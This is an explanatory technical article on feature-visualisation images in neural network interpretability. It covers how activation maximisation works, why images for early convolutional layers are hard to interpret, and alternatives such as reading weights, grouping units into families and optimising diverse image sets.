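# Why feature-visualisation images from neural networks are hard to interpret

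## What is a feature-visualisation image, and how is it made?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying neural networks that work on images. It produces an artificial picture that makes one chosen part of a trained network respond strongly. A person then tries to work out from the picture what that part responds to in general. Some pictures show something familiar, such as fur, eyes or wheels, but many show swirls and tilings with no obvious name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings.

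The idea has a precedent in a neuroscience experiment of the 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In a survey of the method's first decade, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try images one by one, but with an artificial network, a computer can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the response.

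### Layers, units, channels and receptive fields

A small convolutional network might sort colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, such as "dog" and "ship". Its first layer has 16 filters. Each filter is a set of 27 numbers, called weights, one for each of the three colour values at each pixel of a 3-by-3 patch. To apply a filter to a patch, the network multiplies each colour value by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's response at that position. Applying the same filter at every position gives a 32-by-32 map of responses, called a channel. Each position in the map is a neuron, so the first layer has 16 channels and 16,384 neurons. The word "unit" can refer to either a neuron or a channel. A neuron gives one number per image, and so does a channel when the responses in its map are averaged.

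After the first layer, the network halves each map's width and height by keeping only the largest response in every 2-by-2 block. The second layer applies 3-by-3 filters to the 16 smaller maps, as the first layer did to the three colours. The network halves the resulting maps in the same way, and a third layer applies 3-by-3 filters to them. Finally, the network averages each channel of the third layer, combines the averages into ten class scores, and chooses the class with the highest score.

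A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the original photograph that can affect it. In this network it measures 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 8 by 8 in the second and 18 by 18 in the third, while a class score depends on the whole photograph. Networks in real use have the same general design but are larger. Inception V1, an image classifier that appears often in this literature, has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*.

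### Climbing from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the procedure and named it activation maximisation. Write a(x) for the response of the chosen unit to an image x. The aim is to find

`x* = argmax a(x), over all allowed images x`

that is, the allowed image with the highest response. The word "allowed" is needed because anyone can raise the response of a first-layer neuron without limit just by scaling up the pixel values. Erhan and colleagues therefore admitted only images of one fixed norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). Under that rule the first layer has an exact solution. The response there is a weighted sum of pixel values, and among all patches of equal norm the sum is largest for the patch proportional to the weights. The best image for a first-layer neuron is a picture of its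 own filter.

Deeper units have no such formula, so the computer searches by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Run the image through the network and record the response a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the response would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction the gradient indicates: `x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x`, where ε sets the size of the step.
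5. Bring the image back within the allowed set (for Erhan and colleagues, by rescaling it to the fixed norm) and return to step 2.

Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, whereas training uses the same kind of gradient to change the weights while the images stay fixed. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the response no longer rose by much. Later researchers tend to fix the number of steps in advance. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its images, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows the image at three points in one such run. It begins as noise, then circles emerge, and the last image has the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

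Gradient ascent may not find the image that activates a unit most strongly, because a deep unit's response can have many local maxima and the search stops at whichever one it reaches. Erhan and colleagues tested this by starting from nine different random images, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were tiny, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. With patches of 20 by 20, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. In modern networks, gradient ascent alone tends to produce fine-grained noise, so practitioners add constraints, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, to keep the image legible.

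### Which response to maximise

The same algorithm gives very different images depending on what a(x) stands for. If a(x) is the response of a single neuron, only the pixels inside that neuron's receptive field can have a nonzero gradient. For a third-layer neuron in the example network, a pattern would form in a patch of at most 18 by 18 pixels, and the rest of the image would remain the initial noise.

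For a whole channel, a(x) is the sum or average over all positions in the map. Every position pulls its own patch towards the same pattern, so channel images often show one pattern repeated across the image. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* are channel images. Channels are also more practical because, as *Learned Features* points out, a network may contain millions of neurons, too many for anyone to look at an image for each.

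DeepDream, the technique behind the dream-like pictures that Google researchers published in 2015, maximises the squared responses of an entire layer. It usually starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns the layer already responds to there, so that they fill the image.

Images made from a class score are the easiest to relate to a word, because the class has a name. Zhu and Cangelosi made images for the "ladybug" class in four networks, and all four contained red-and-black spotted patterns. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, clusters of ladybirds appeared. Class images are seldom coherent scenes. Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with segments of pepper scattered around, and they ask whether the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local cues such as shiny green skin. They leave open another explanation, which is that changing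 an image pixel by pixel makes it easy to add more fragments but hard to arrange them.

Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities, so one could maximise the probability of a class instead of its score. The probability is the exponential of the class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising raw scores, though they were not certain that this effect was the reason. But Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the raw "hartebeest" score is likely to raise the "impala" score too, because the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

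### Why not simply look for photographs?

An alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest response, often the top nine. These photographs are called dataset examples. Erhan and colleagues considered them first and saw several difficulties. Somebody has to decide how many to keep and how to extract what they have in common. Worse, perhaps only part of each photograph drives the response, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, and one cannot tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

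The argument for synthesis is that it avoids this last difficulty. Birds and branches occur together in photographs, but gradient ascent starts from noise and adds only what raises the unit's response. If branches don't affect the response, no branch should appear. Olah and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

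In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised a feature in part of Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images, and obtained pictures of delicate coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset examples for the feature shared no object or texture, only an arrangement along the same diagonal, and the two researchers judged that this would not have been clear from the examples alone. Two details make the pictures weaker evidence of what normally causes the response. The synthetic images drove the response to between 7 and 10.6, while normal operation reached at most 3 to 4, so they show behaviour well outside the ordinary range. The search also started from a picture that the network had generated with the same feature turned up, after starting from noise had led only to more noise. Anything already in that picture may have remained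 without causing the response.

The argument can also lead to interpretations that need further testing. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) found a feature that was active on brown grass in photographs, but some of the synthetic images for it contained birds. They suggest that animals also influence the feature. They may be right, and comparing photographs of the same grass with and without a bird would help test this.

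Olah and colleagues concede that dataset examples have the clear advantage of variety and can cover weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. Gradient ascent usually produces a single extreme case. Many researchers now print both kinds of image side by side.

### Edges first, objects last

Feature-visualisation images are a main source of the best-known claim about how image classifiers work, which is that successive layers respond to edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects and finally whole objects. Erhan and colleagues concluded in 2009 that units in higher layers represent more complicated features, built from combinations of lower ones. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a similar progression in MobileNet, from edges, gradients and fine stripes in the early layers to honeycombs, grids and spirals in the middle, and then to fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in the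 late layers.

These descriptions, such as Zhu and Cangelosi's phrase "suggestive of flowers or faces" for the late layers, are the researchers' own impressions of their images. The claim that objects come last follows partly from the receptive fields, since a neuron that depends on nine pixels cannot distinguish a dog from a ship. Network Dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, provides further support. It compares a channel's responses with photographs in which people have marked objects, materials and colours by hand. According to *Learned Features*, it also found colours and textures in lower layers and parts and objects in higher ones. This tendency has many exceptions, though, and the method could match no human concept to 193 of the 512 channels in a late layer of VGG, another well-known classifier.

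### From 2009 to 2026

Erhan and colleagues studied three-layer networks that had learned without labels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to convolutional classifiers and made images of whole classes. Earlier images had been hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) used new constraints to produce clearer ones for every layer. By 2017, Olah and colleagues had published an image for every channel of GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1.

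Since then both the networks and the units have changed. Many current systems are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let information pass between all the patches in every layer, so even an early unit can depend on the whole image. The same algorithm works on these networks because it needs only a response and its gradient, but the images are sometimes harder to read. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that older methods gave repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on both large convolutional networks and large transformers, and proposed matching the internal statistics of real photographs instead of maximising a response.

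Researchers have also changed what they visualise. Many neurons and channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things, so no single picture can sum them up. Some researchers instead visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activity and has a strength for every image, which can take the place of a(x). Flovik's golf ball, the diagonal strokes and the brown grass all came from such features. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a network trained on microscope images of nerve cells, some derived from patients with Parkinson's disease. Researchers still visualise plain convolutional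 units too. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, applies the method to the filters of a small classifier of bacterial colonies.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Nearly all of these works describe some images as more interpretable than others, but "interpretable" can mean at least three things: that a person can recognise a pattern in the image, name the pattern, or use the image to predict how the unit will respond to other images.

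Most researchers report what they recognise in the images. Park and colleagues recognised two cell components clustered around the nucleus in theirs, which someone without their training might take for specks. A stronger response does not make an image easier to recognise. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes images optimised for the predicted response of a brain area that specialises in faces, and the image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response.

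A viewer can see a distinct pattern and still have no word for it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four people and two AI models look at sets of images for 100 sparse autoencoder features, score from 1 to 4 how clear a shared concept was, and describe it in their own words. The human raters scored two older methods almost equally, at 1.92 and 1.95, but the descriptions varied less for the second (0.264 against 0.292 on the study's measure of spread). The researchers' own method scored about a point higher, at 2.92, while the spread fell only a little further, to 0.251. Agreement on how to describe the images therefore did not improve as much as their clarity, though the comparison is rough because there were only six raters and the measure of spread itself gives more weight to high scores.

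Prediction is a separate ability, which researchers measure by showing people images for a unit and asking which of two new images activates it more. Someone might pass by matching stripes to stripes without being able to name them, or fail despite having a confident name for what the unit detects. Olah and colleagues show an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, made for a unit that responds mostly to the texture of fur. From that image alone, a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The response to fur became clear from further images and then from photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon.

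## Why are the images for early layers hard to read?

The image for the fur unit, near the middle of Inception V1, wrongly suggested a detector of dogs' heads, but it did contain eyes. Images for the first few layers mostly show stripes, dots, soft patches of colour and fine grain. A viewer may not be able to tell whether such a pattern reflects the unit or the procedure that made the picture. This is partly because of what early units respond to and how little of the image they depend on, and partly because the search returns a single picture even where many different pictures would activate the unit equally well. Late layers share some of these difficulties, and a few researchers have found early images easier to read than later ones.

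### Few words for what early units respond to

The first layer of a trained image classifier consists mostly of two kinds of filter. One responds to a few parallel light and dark bars that fade towards the border of the patch, a pattern known as a Gabor patch. The other responds to a contrast between two colours, such as blue next to yellow.

Dozens of units in the same early layer may respond to edges but differ in the angle, width and colours of the bars. The word "edge" doesn't distinguish these units, so a viewer would need a description closer to a measurement. Units in late layers are easier to tell apart by name, because people already have thousands of words for objects and their parts.

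Some early units respond to things that have no common name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen such neurons in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through Inception V1. They respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and smooth, slowly varying shading on the other. Their feature-visualisation images show this contrast, but few people would know what to call it. The researchers checked their interpretation against photographs. Many showed a sharp object, such as the lattice of a microphone, in front of a blurred background, though watermark text also activated the neurons. The researchers then drew test patterns, rotated them, varied how much finer one side was than the other, and recorded each neuron's response. Every neuron had a limited range of preferred angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

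A unit without a name can still be understood, but in this case it took much more than looking at the images. The finely textured side appeared only in greens and magentas, so someone with only the images might have thought that the detectors responded mainly to colour. The researchers suspect that the greens and magentas came from a slight colour preference in the units that feed the detectors.

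An accurate name for a feature can also mislead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature, in the earliest layer it examines, that detects L-shaped corners. The feature responds only when the corner is well aligned with the transformer's grid of patches, and not when the same corner straddles several patches. A person who relied on the name "L-shaped corner" would therefore often predict the response wrongly.

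### A patch of a few pixels

A first-layer neuron in the small example network depends on nine pixels, so its image is a three-by-three grid of coloured dots, and enlarging it adds no detail. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) printed the 32 first-layer filters of a network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. Each filter was three pixels by three, and they wrote that looking at the values gives "little to no information".

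Dataset examples for early units are also hard to read, because only a tiny part of each photograph drives the response. The vision transformer researchers found that early features seemed uninterpretable at first but became consistently readable once they looked at the patch that had activated the feature. They used real photographs, so small receptive fields must cause trouble even without synthesis artefacts.

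An image for a whole channel is easier to see because its motif repeats, but it can misrepresent the individual neurons. In the first layer of the example network, two neighbouring neurons share six of their nine pixels. A pixel that should be bright for one neuron may need to be dark for the next, so the channel image is a compromise among all of them. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, give an example from VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers. The best image for a single neuron had a circular pattern in the top right of the patch, with rays pointing to the bottom left. When they optimised a larger image for all positions at once, the circular pattern disappeared and they got a field of slanted edges.

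The larger image also hides whether position matters. Shifting the whole image by a pixel leaves any convolutional channel's average response the same, apart from effects at the border, even if the channel's individual neurons are very sensitive to where in their patch the pattern falls.

### The first layer, worked exactly

For first-layer units it is possible to calculate the best image by hand, and the calculation shows how much depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the unit. Suppose a neuron depends on three grey pixels in a row, with weights w = (-1, 2, -1). Its response is

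`a(x) = w·x = -x₁ + 2x₂ - x₃`

which is high when the middle pixel is bright and its neighbours are dark. The neuron detects a thin bright line. (Replacing negative totals with zero does not change which image is best, so the formula leaves that step out.)

As before, x needs a limit, and one option is to fix its length at 1. The response then equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and x, and it is greatest when the two point in the same direction:

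`x* = w/‖w‖ = (-1, 2, -1)/√6 ≈ (-0.41, 0.82, -0.41)`

The response to this image is √6, or about 2.45. The image is the same as the filter except for its overall strength. A screen cannot show negative brightness, so researchers normally display zero as mid-grey. The picture then shows a bright pixel between two moderately dark ones.

Another option is to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, as in an ordinary image file. The pixels no longer compete for a shared budget, so each one can be chosen separately. A pixel with a positive weight should be 1 and a pixel with a negative weight should be 0:

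`x* = (0, 1, 0)`, with a response of 2

This picture keeps only the signs of the weights. A neuron with weights (-5, 1, -0.1) would produce the same picture, although it responds mainly to darkness on the left. Under the length limit, its image would be about (-0.98, 0.20, -0.02), making the difference between the two neurons obvious. If a pixel's weight is zero, nothing moves the pixel from its random starting value, so a speck of the initial noise remains in the final image.

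Erhan and colleagues tried both limits on networks trained on handwritten digits, and the images were worse when pixels had to stay between 0 and 1. They argued that an image meant to look like a filter does not have to obey the limits of a real photograph. The calculation no longer holds exactly in deeper layers, but overdriven pixels still occur there. Webb and colleagues saw images for their fourth layer become "blown out" and lose finer detail when the search ran for too many steps.

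### When the right answer looks like noise

The same three weights can also give an example of a channel image. The filter slides along a row of pixels with values between 0 and 1, and we look for the row with the highest average response. A bright pixel between two dark ones gives 2, and a dark pixel between two bright ones gives -2, which the network replaces with zero. A row of alternating dark and bright pixels therefore averages 1.

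No row gives a higher average response than strict alternation, which gives 1. The weights add up to zero, so the responses before the replacement also add up to zero, ignoring the ends of the row. The positive responses must then total half the combined size of all the responses. Since no response can be larger than 2 in size, the average after the replacement is at most 1.

The best row therefore alternates between dark and bright pixels, which makes the finest stripes an image can contain. The filter only compares pixels within a row, so each row of a full picture can start with either dark or bright. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel checkerboard and a jumble of randomly offset rows all produce the maximum response. Anyone shown the checkerboard or the jumble would probably assume the visualisation had gone wrong.

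Images for early layers can look like optimisation artefacts, because unconstrained gradient ascent often produces similar patterns. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised without constraints for the "bell pepper" class. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, unnaturally coloured noise. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Feature Visualization* that they did not fully understand where these patterns come from, though they considered strided convolution and pooling an important part of the explanation.

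A convolution with a stride of two moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a blank image of 16 by 16 pixels and a 2 by 2 filter, three of whose weights are 1 and the fourth -1. At a stride of two the filter's positions do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed response therefore repeats the filter across the image, with -1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. A step along this gradient would add a regular grid of dark dots to the blank image.

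Larger filters produce grids because their positions overlap unevenly. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, every other pixel along a row lies under two positions of the filter, and the rest lie under one. In two dimensions, a pixel can lie under one, two or four positions. Even if all the weights are equal, some pixels have four times the gradient of others. Computing the gradient of a convolution uses an operation called deconvolution, or transposed convolution. Image-generating networks use the same operation to enlarge their pictures. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah attribute much of the chequered texture in those pictures to this operation.

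Max-pooling breaks up the gradient in a different way. It keeps only the largest response in each block, so in a block of four, the other three positions receive a gradient of zero. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured how much of the gradient consisted of fine detail and found a jump at each max-pooling step. The gradient contained much less fine detail when average-pooling replaced max-pooling. The paper studied heatmaps that mark which pixels matter to a classification, not feature visualisation, but those heatmaps rely on the same kind of gradient.

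All this should make late layers noisier than early ones. In the example network, there are two pooling steps between the image and a class score, but none between the image and a first-layer neuron. Szokalski and Modrzejewski make the same point about their method, in which the gradient for a deeper layer takes a longer path through more convolutional blocks, which add chequered patterns.

A problem specific to early layers is that noise can look like the correct answer. A viewer can ignore grain over a recognisable eye, but when a unit responds to fine texture, the grain may be what it responds to. The usual remedy, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, makes this worse because it penalises the finest texture most. In a row of pixels that alternates between black and white, every difference is as large as possible.

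### Many best images, one picture

Even a clean image leaves out the changes that would make no difference to the unit. These changes are called invariances, and a short calculation shows how a picture can conceal one. Let w₁ and w₂ be two patterns of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let the unit's response be

`a(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²`

where x again has length 1. The response is the squared length of the part of x that lies in the plane containing w₁ and w₂. It can be at most 1, and it equals 1 whenever x lies wholly in that plane, which means that

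`x = cos(t)·w₁ + sin(t)·w₂`

for some angle t. The response to such an image is cos²(t) + sin²(t), which is 1 for every t. There is a whole circle of best images, among them w₁, w₂ and the photographic negative of w₁. Gradient ascent stops at one of them, and the random starting image determines which.

Neuroscientists call this formula the energy model when w₁ and w₂ are Gabor patches whose bars are offset by a quarter of a cycle. Changing t then slides the bars sideways within the patch. The model describes complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to bars of a certain angle and width wherever the light and dark parts fall. Simple cells respond only when the light and dark parts are in the right places. As Cadena and colleagues point out, activation maximisation produces a single Gabor patch for both kinds of cell, so it misses what distinguishes them.

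Several runs from different starting images could reveal the circle if the unit were perfectly invariant, but a more realistic unit is only roughly invariant. Cadena and colleagues modelled one whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every position of the bars, with one position slightly better than the rest. Four of six runs ended at that position. Nguyen and colleagues likewise report that searches from different random images often converge on similar results. It is easy to mistake such agreement for evidence that the unit responds to only one pattern. The same caution applies to the nine starts that gave Erhan and colleagues roughly the same picture.

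Cadena and colleagues also showed that trained networks have large invariances in quite early layers. They searched for sets of images that differed as much as possible, measured by the activity of the layer below, while keeping the average response above 90% of the maximum. Compared with ordinary repeated runs, the smallest difference between any two images in a set at least doubled for all 256 channels in VGG-19's fifth convolutional layer, and grew a hundredfold for some. The increase was much smaller in a network of the same design with random weights, so the invariance came mostly from training.

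One of the VGG-19 units responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the grid's position or angle or the background's colour. Another responded to a circular outline in the lower half of its patch. The outline's location mattered, but its size and colour could vary a good deal. A single picture of the grid would show one angle and one background colour, and a viewer couldn't tell from it that neither mattered.

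How much an image fails to show varies between networks. In the early layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same classification task, Cadena and colleagues found hardly any units that responded to a texture regardless of its position. Invariances also occur in late layers, where a unit for dogs may respond to both a dog's face and its profile. But people know from experience that a dog seen from the side is still a dog, so they can guess how the unit might generalise, whereas they have no such knowledge about a set of stripes.

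### Two patterns in one picture

The image for a polysemantic unit may also show a mixture of patterns that rarely occurs in photographs. Suppose a unit adds up its responses to two unrelated patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, counting negative responses as zero. Either pattern alone gives a response of 1, but an equal blend, scaled back to length 1, gives √2 (about 1.41). Gradient ascent therefore leads to the blend, even if no photograph in the training data contains both patterns in the same place.

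Mixtures of features are harder to spot in early layers than in late ones. In a late layer, viewers can often see that the features do not belong together. For example, Olah and colleagues show a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. In an early layer, the features might be sets of stripes at different angles, and their blend is a plaid, which looks like a texture in its own right.

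In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found mixed units of this kind in the first few layers of Inception V1. An earlier survey of those layers could not categorise neuron 44 of the second convolutional layer. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer, and it split the neuron into several features. Some responded to gradual changes in brightness at various angles, some to colour contrast, and some to bars regardless of their exact position.

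Another neuron, in the layer after mixed3a, had been called a "double curve" detector because it responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder divided it mainly into two features for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with greater pressure to use few features at a time. As the pressure rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. This supports the view that the neuron combines two separate detectors, although the double-curve feature never disappeared in the results she reports.

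Gorton also found features for curves at angles that no single neuron was tuned to. Images of every neuron in that layer would have missed those curve detectors, however clear each image was. She presents her findings as examples and did not count systematically, so we cannot tell from them how many early neurons are mixed.

### The case that early images are the clear ones

The images for early layers are arguably easy to read. In the first layer, the filters can be displayed directly, without running a search. Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009 that such displays were already common. The filters often looked like pen strokes in networks trained on digits and like edges in networks trained on natural images. Activation maximisation was meant for the layers above, which lacked a good visualisation method.

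They also warned against judging a network by its first layer. The first-layer filters in one of their two models lacked the usual edge-like appearance, and someone who saw only those filters might have dismissed it as a poor model of natural images. But its second-layer images contained Gabor patches and gratings.

Webb and colleagues report most clearly that early images are easier to read than late ones. Their network had ten convolutional layers and classified small fluorescence images of lymphocytes and neutrophils with 95% accuracy. They made channel images for every layer and hand-picked some to show the variety in each. The first couple of layers appeared to deal with blocks of colour and edges, and later ones with textures, patterns and then shapes. Beyond the sixth layer, the images became harder to interpret, and a few similar patterns dominated most of them.

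To explain this, they compared their network to one that distinguishes cats from dogs. The last layers of the cat-and-dog network should focus on the differences between the two animals, and it is not obvious what a picture of a difference would look like. Two types of blood cell are more alike than cats and dogs, so the images from the blood cell network might be "fundamentally undecipherable" to people.

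That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their own results suggest another. Their plots of each layer's activity showed the two cell types already well separated from the seventh layer onwards, and they thought some of the layers were probably redundant. The late images may have been obscure because those layers had little left to learn. In either case, late images are readable in other networks because the training data are full of objects with everyday names, which a network with two unfamiliar classes lacks.

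In the vision transformer study, human raters generally found features in the early and late layers more interpretable than those in the middle, where some responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. The researchers sampled 640 displays per layer, some for raw neurons and some for sparse autoencoder features. Raters, including 16 non-experts, judged each display as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. The ratings suggest that early features are not inherently obscure. But the displays were real photographs with the relevant patches marked, so the ratings don't show how readable synthetic images of the same features would be.

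Zhu and Cangelosi, who did use synthetic images, considered the early representations of a vision transformer "less readily interpretable" than the edges and stripes they had seen in MobileNet. They think this is because a transformer mixes information from the whole image from the start, though this is also their own impression.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "interpretable". When Webb and colleagues call early images easier, they mean that a person can recognise a familiar kind of pattern, such as edges, and name it. Cadena and colleagues are concerned with prediction. They object that a person can learn too little about a unit from a single image, because it doesn't show which other images would activate the unit just as strongly. An image can meet the first standard without meeting the second. For instance, someone who knows that a layer detects edges and blocks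 of colour still can't predict which of its 32 channels will respond most to a particular blood cell. For their second layer, Webb and colleagues showed the synthetic images alongside the cells that activated each channel most and maps of where the channel responded in real cells.

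## How can an early-layer unit be studied when one image is not enough?

A unit's weights determine its response completely, so the most direct alternative to an image is to read them.

### Reading the weights

Researchers can display first-layer filters directly as small pictures. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, explains that people seldom look at the weights of other layers because, for example, a second-layer weight applies to a first-layer channel and means little unless one knows what that channel responds to.

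Once the first layer is clear, the second can be quite easy to follow. Take the line detector from before, w = (-1, 2, -1), and a second filter with the opposite weights, (1, -2, 1), which responds to a dark line between brighter pixels. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 1 to each of them and ignores everything else. Its response is

`a(x) = max(0, w·x) + max(0, -w·x) = |w·x|`

which is 2 for a bright line (0, 1, 0) and also 2 for a dark line (1, 0, 1). The weights reveal at once that the unit detects thin lines of either kind, while gradient ascent would produce only one of the two. Inception V1 has units much like this. Its first-layer edge filters nearly always come in opposite pairs, and some second-layer units add up both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

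Weights can also show what lowers a unit's response. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article, describes a black-and-white detector in mixed3a. Most of its weights to colour-sensitive channels are negative, so its response falls as the picture gets more colourful. Someone who saw only a grey pattern in the unit's image might think the pattern mattered.

The work grows quickly with depth. A second-layer neuron in the small example network has 144 weights, one for each of nine positions in 16 maps. Anyone who misreads a second-layer unit will also misread the third-layer units that depend on it. A large weight also matters little if its channel is rarely active.

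Researchers can check their interpretation of a network's weights by using it to set weights by hand instead of training them. Olah's team wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves, and the two sets respond similarly across a range of angles and radii. The team's account of the weights is therefore enough to produce a curve detector, though different weights might also produce one.

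### Sorting the units into families

By 2020 Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI had sorted the channels in the first five layers of Inception V1 into families whose members seemed to detect the same thing at different angles, sizes or colours. They judged what each channel detected from its feature-visualisation image, its dataset examples and the weights connecting it to the layers on either side. According to Dynamically Typed, 85% of the first-layer filters fell into two families, one for lines and one for colour contrasts, while the fifth layer (mixed3b) had more than a dozen families.

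Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of early vision, which leaves roughly 200 of the 1,056 channels in these layers not understood. Many of the hard ones were in mixed3b, where units can be too complicated to describe in terms of edges and colours but not yet specific to any object. Olah also estimated that about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons in the whole network were well understood. If both figures are right, the team understood only about a quarter of the later units.

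This is some evidence against the idea that early layers are especially hard to interpret, but it is weaker than it might seem. The team chose to start with early vision because it was small and close to the input, and the team itself judged which units it understood. It also relied on much more than the images.

Grouping the units into families also took judgement. The team suspected that some families were real, considered others merely convenient, and acknowledged that the whole scheme might be "ultimately somewhat arbitrary". They spent weeks studying some units and a few minutes on others.

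In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) looked for families in mixed3b without sorting the units by hand. She trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to take the layer's activity for a photograph and predict its activity for 32 versions of that photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images). To compare two features, she rotated and flipped one until it matched the other as closely as possible. On a map that placed similar features close together, the clusters largely matched the families described in 2020. The method also recovered expected symmetries. A line feature looked the same after half a turn, but a curve feature needed a full turn.

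An ordinary sparse autoencoder produced a map with fuzzier clusters. Gorton counts this in favour of the new method, but she compared the ordinary features without rotating them first. That makes two curve detectors at different angles look less alike, which may explain some of the fuzziness.

### Asking for several images at once

To avoid the near-identical pictures that repeated runs tend to give, *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term, which penalises them for being alike. For each image, the computer takes every pair of filters i and j in a layer, multiplies their responses at each position p, and adds up the products:

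`G(i,j) = Σₚ aᵢ(p)·aⱼ(p)`

The resulting table G records which filters tend to respond together. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of each pair of images, so it is highest when the tables differ most.

The extra images for the fur unit came from this procedure. Some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, which ruled out the idea that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. But the researchers warn that pushing images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes. The procedure can therefore cause the same kind of confusion it cleared up here.

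Cadena and colleagues designed their version for early layers. It searches for six images x₁ to x₆ that together maximise

`Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α·Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ·min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)`

The first term rewards strong responses. The second discourages noise by rewarding images that have a high probability P under a separate model of natural images. The third rewards a larger distance d between the two most similar images in the set, measured by the activity of the layer below. The numbers α and λ weight the second and third terms.

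The researchers used the smallest distance between images because a set can have a large average distance and still contain duplicates. In the energy model of a complex cell, the bars can be at any point in their cycle. Suppose three of the six images have the bars at 0° and the other three at 180°. The average gap over all 15 pairs is 108°, the same as for six images spread evenly around the cycle, 60° apart. The smallest gap is 0° in the first set and 60° in the second, so only the minimum is higher for the set that covers the whole cycle.

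The two methods also measure the difference between images in different ways. Suppose a filter responds with 1 on the left and 0 on the right of one image, and the other way round in a second image. G is 1 in both cases, so the diversity term treats the images as identical. Cadena and colleagues compare the activities themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart. Their method can therefore reveal that a unit responds the same way wherever a pattern falls, whereas the diversity term does not favour images that differ only in the pattern's position.

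However, it can also miss some differences. If the layer below already ignores some change, such as a change of colour, two images that differ only in that respect have a distance of zero, so the search is not rewarded for including both.

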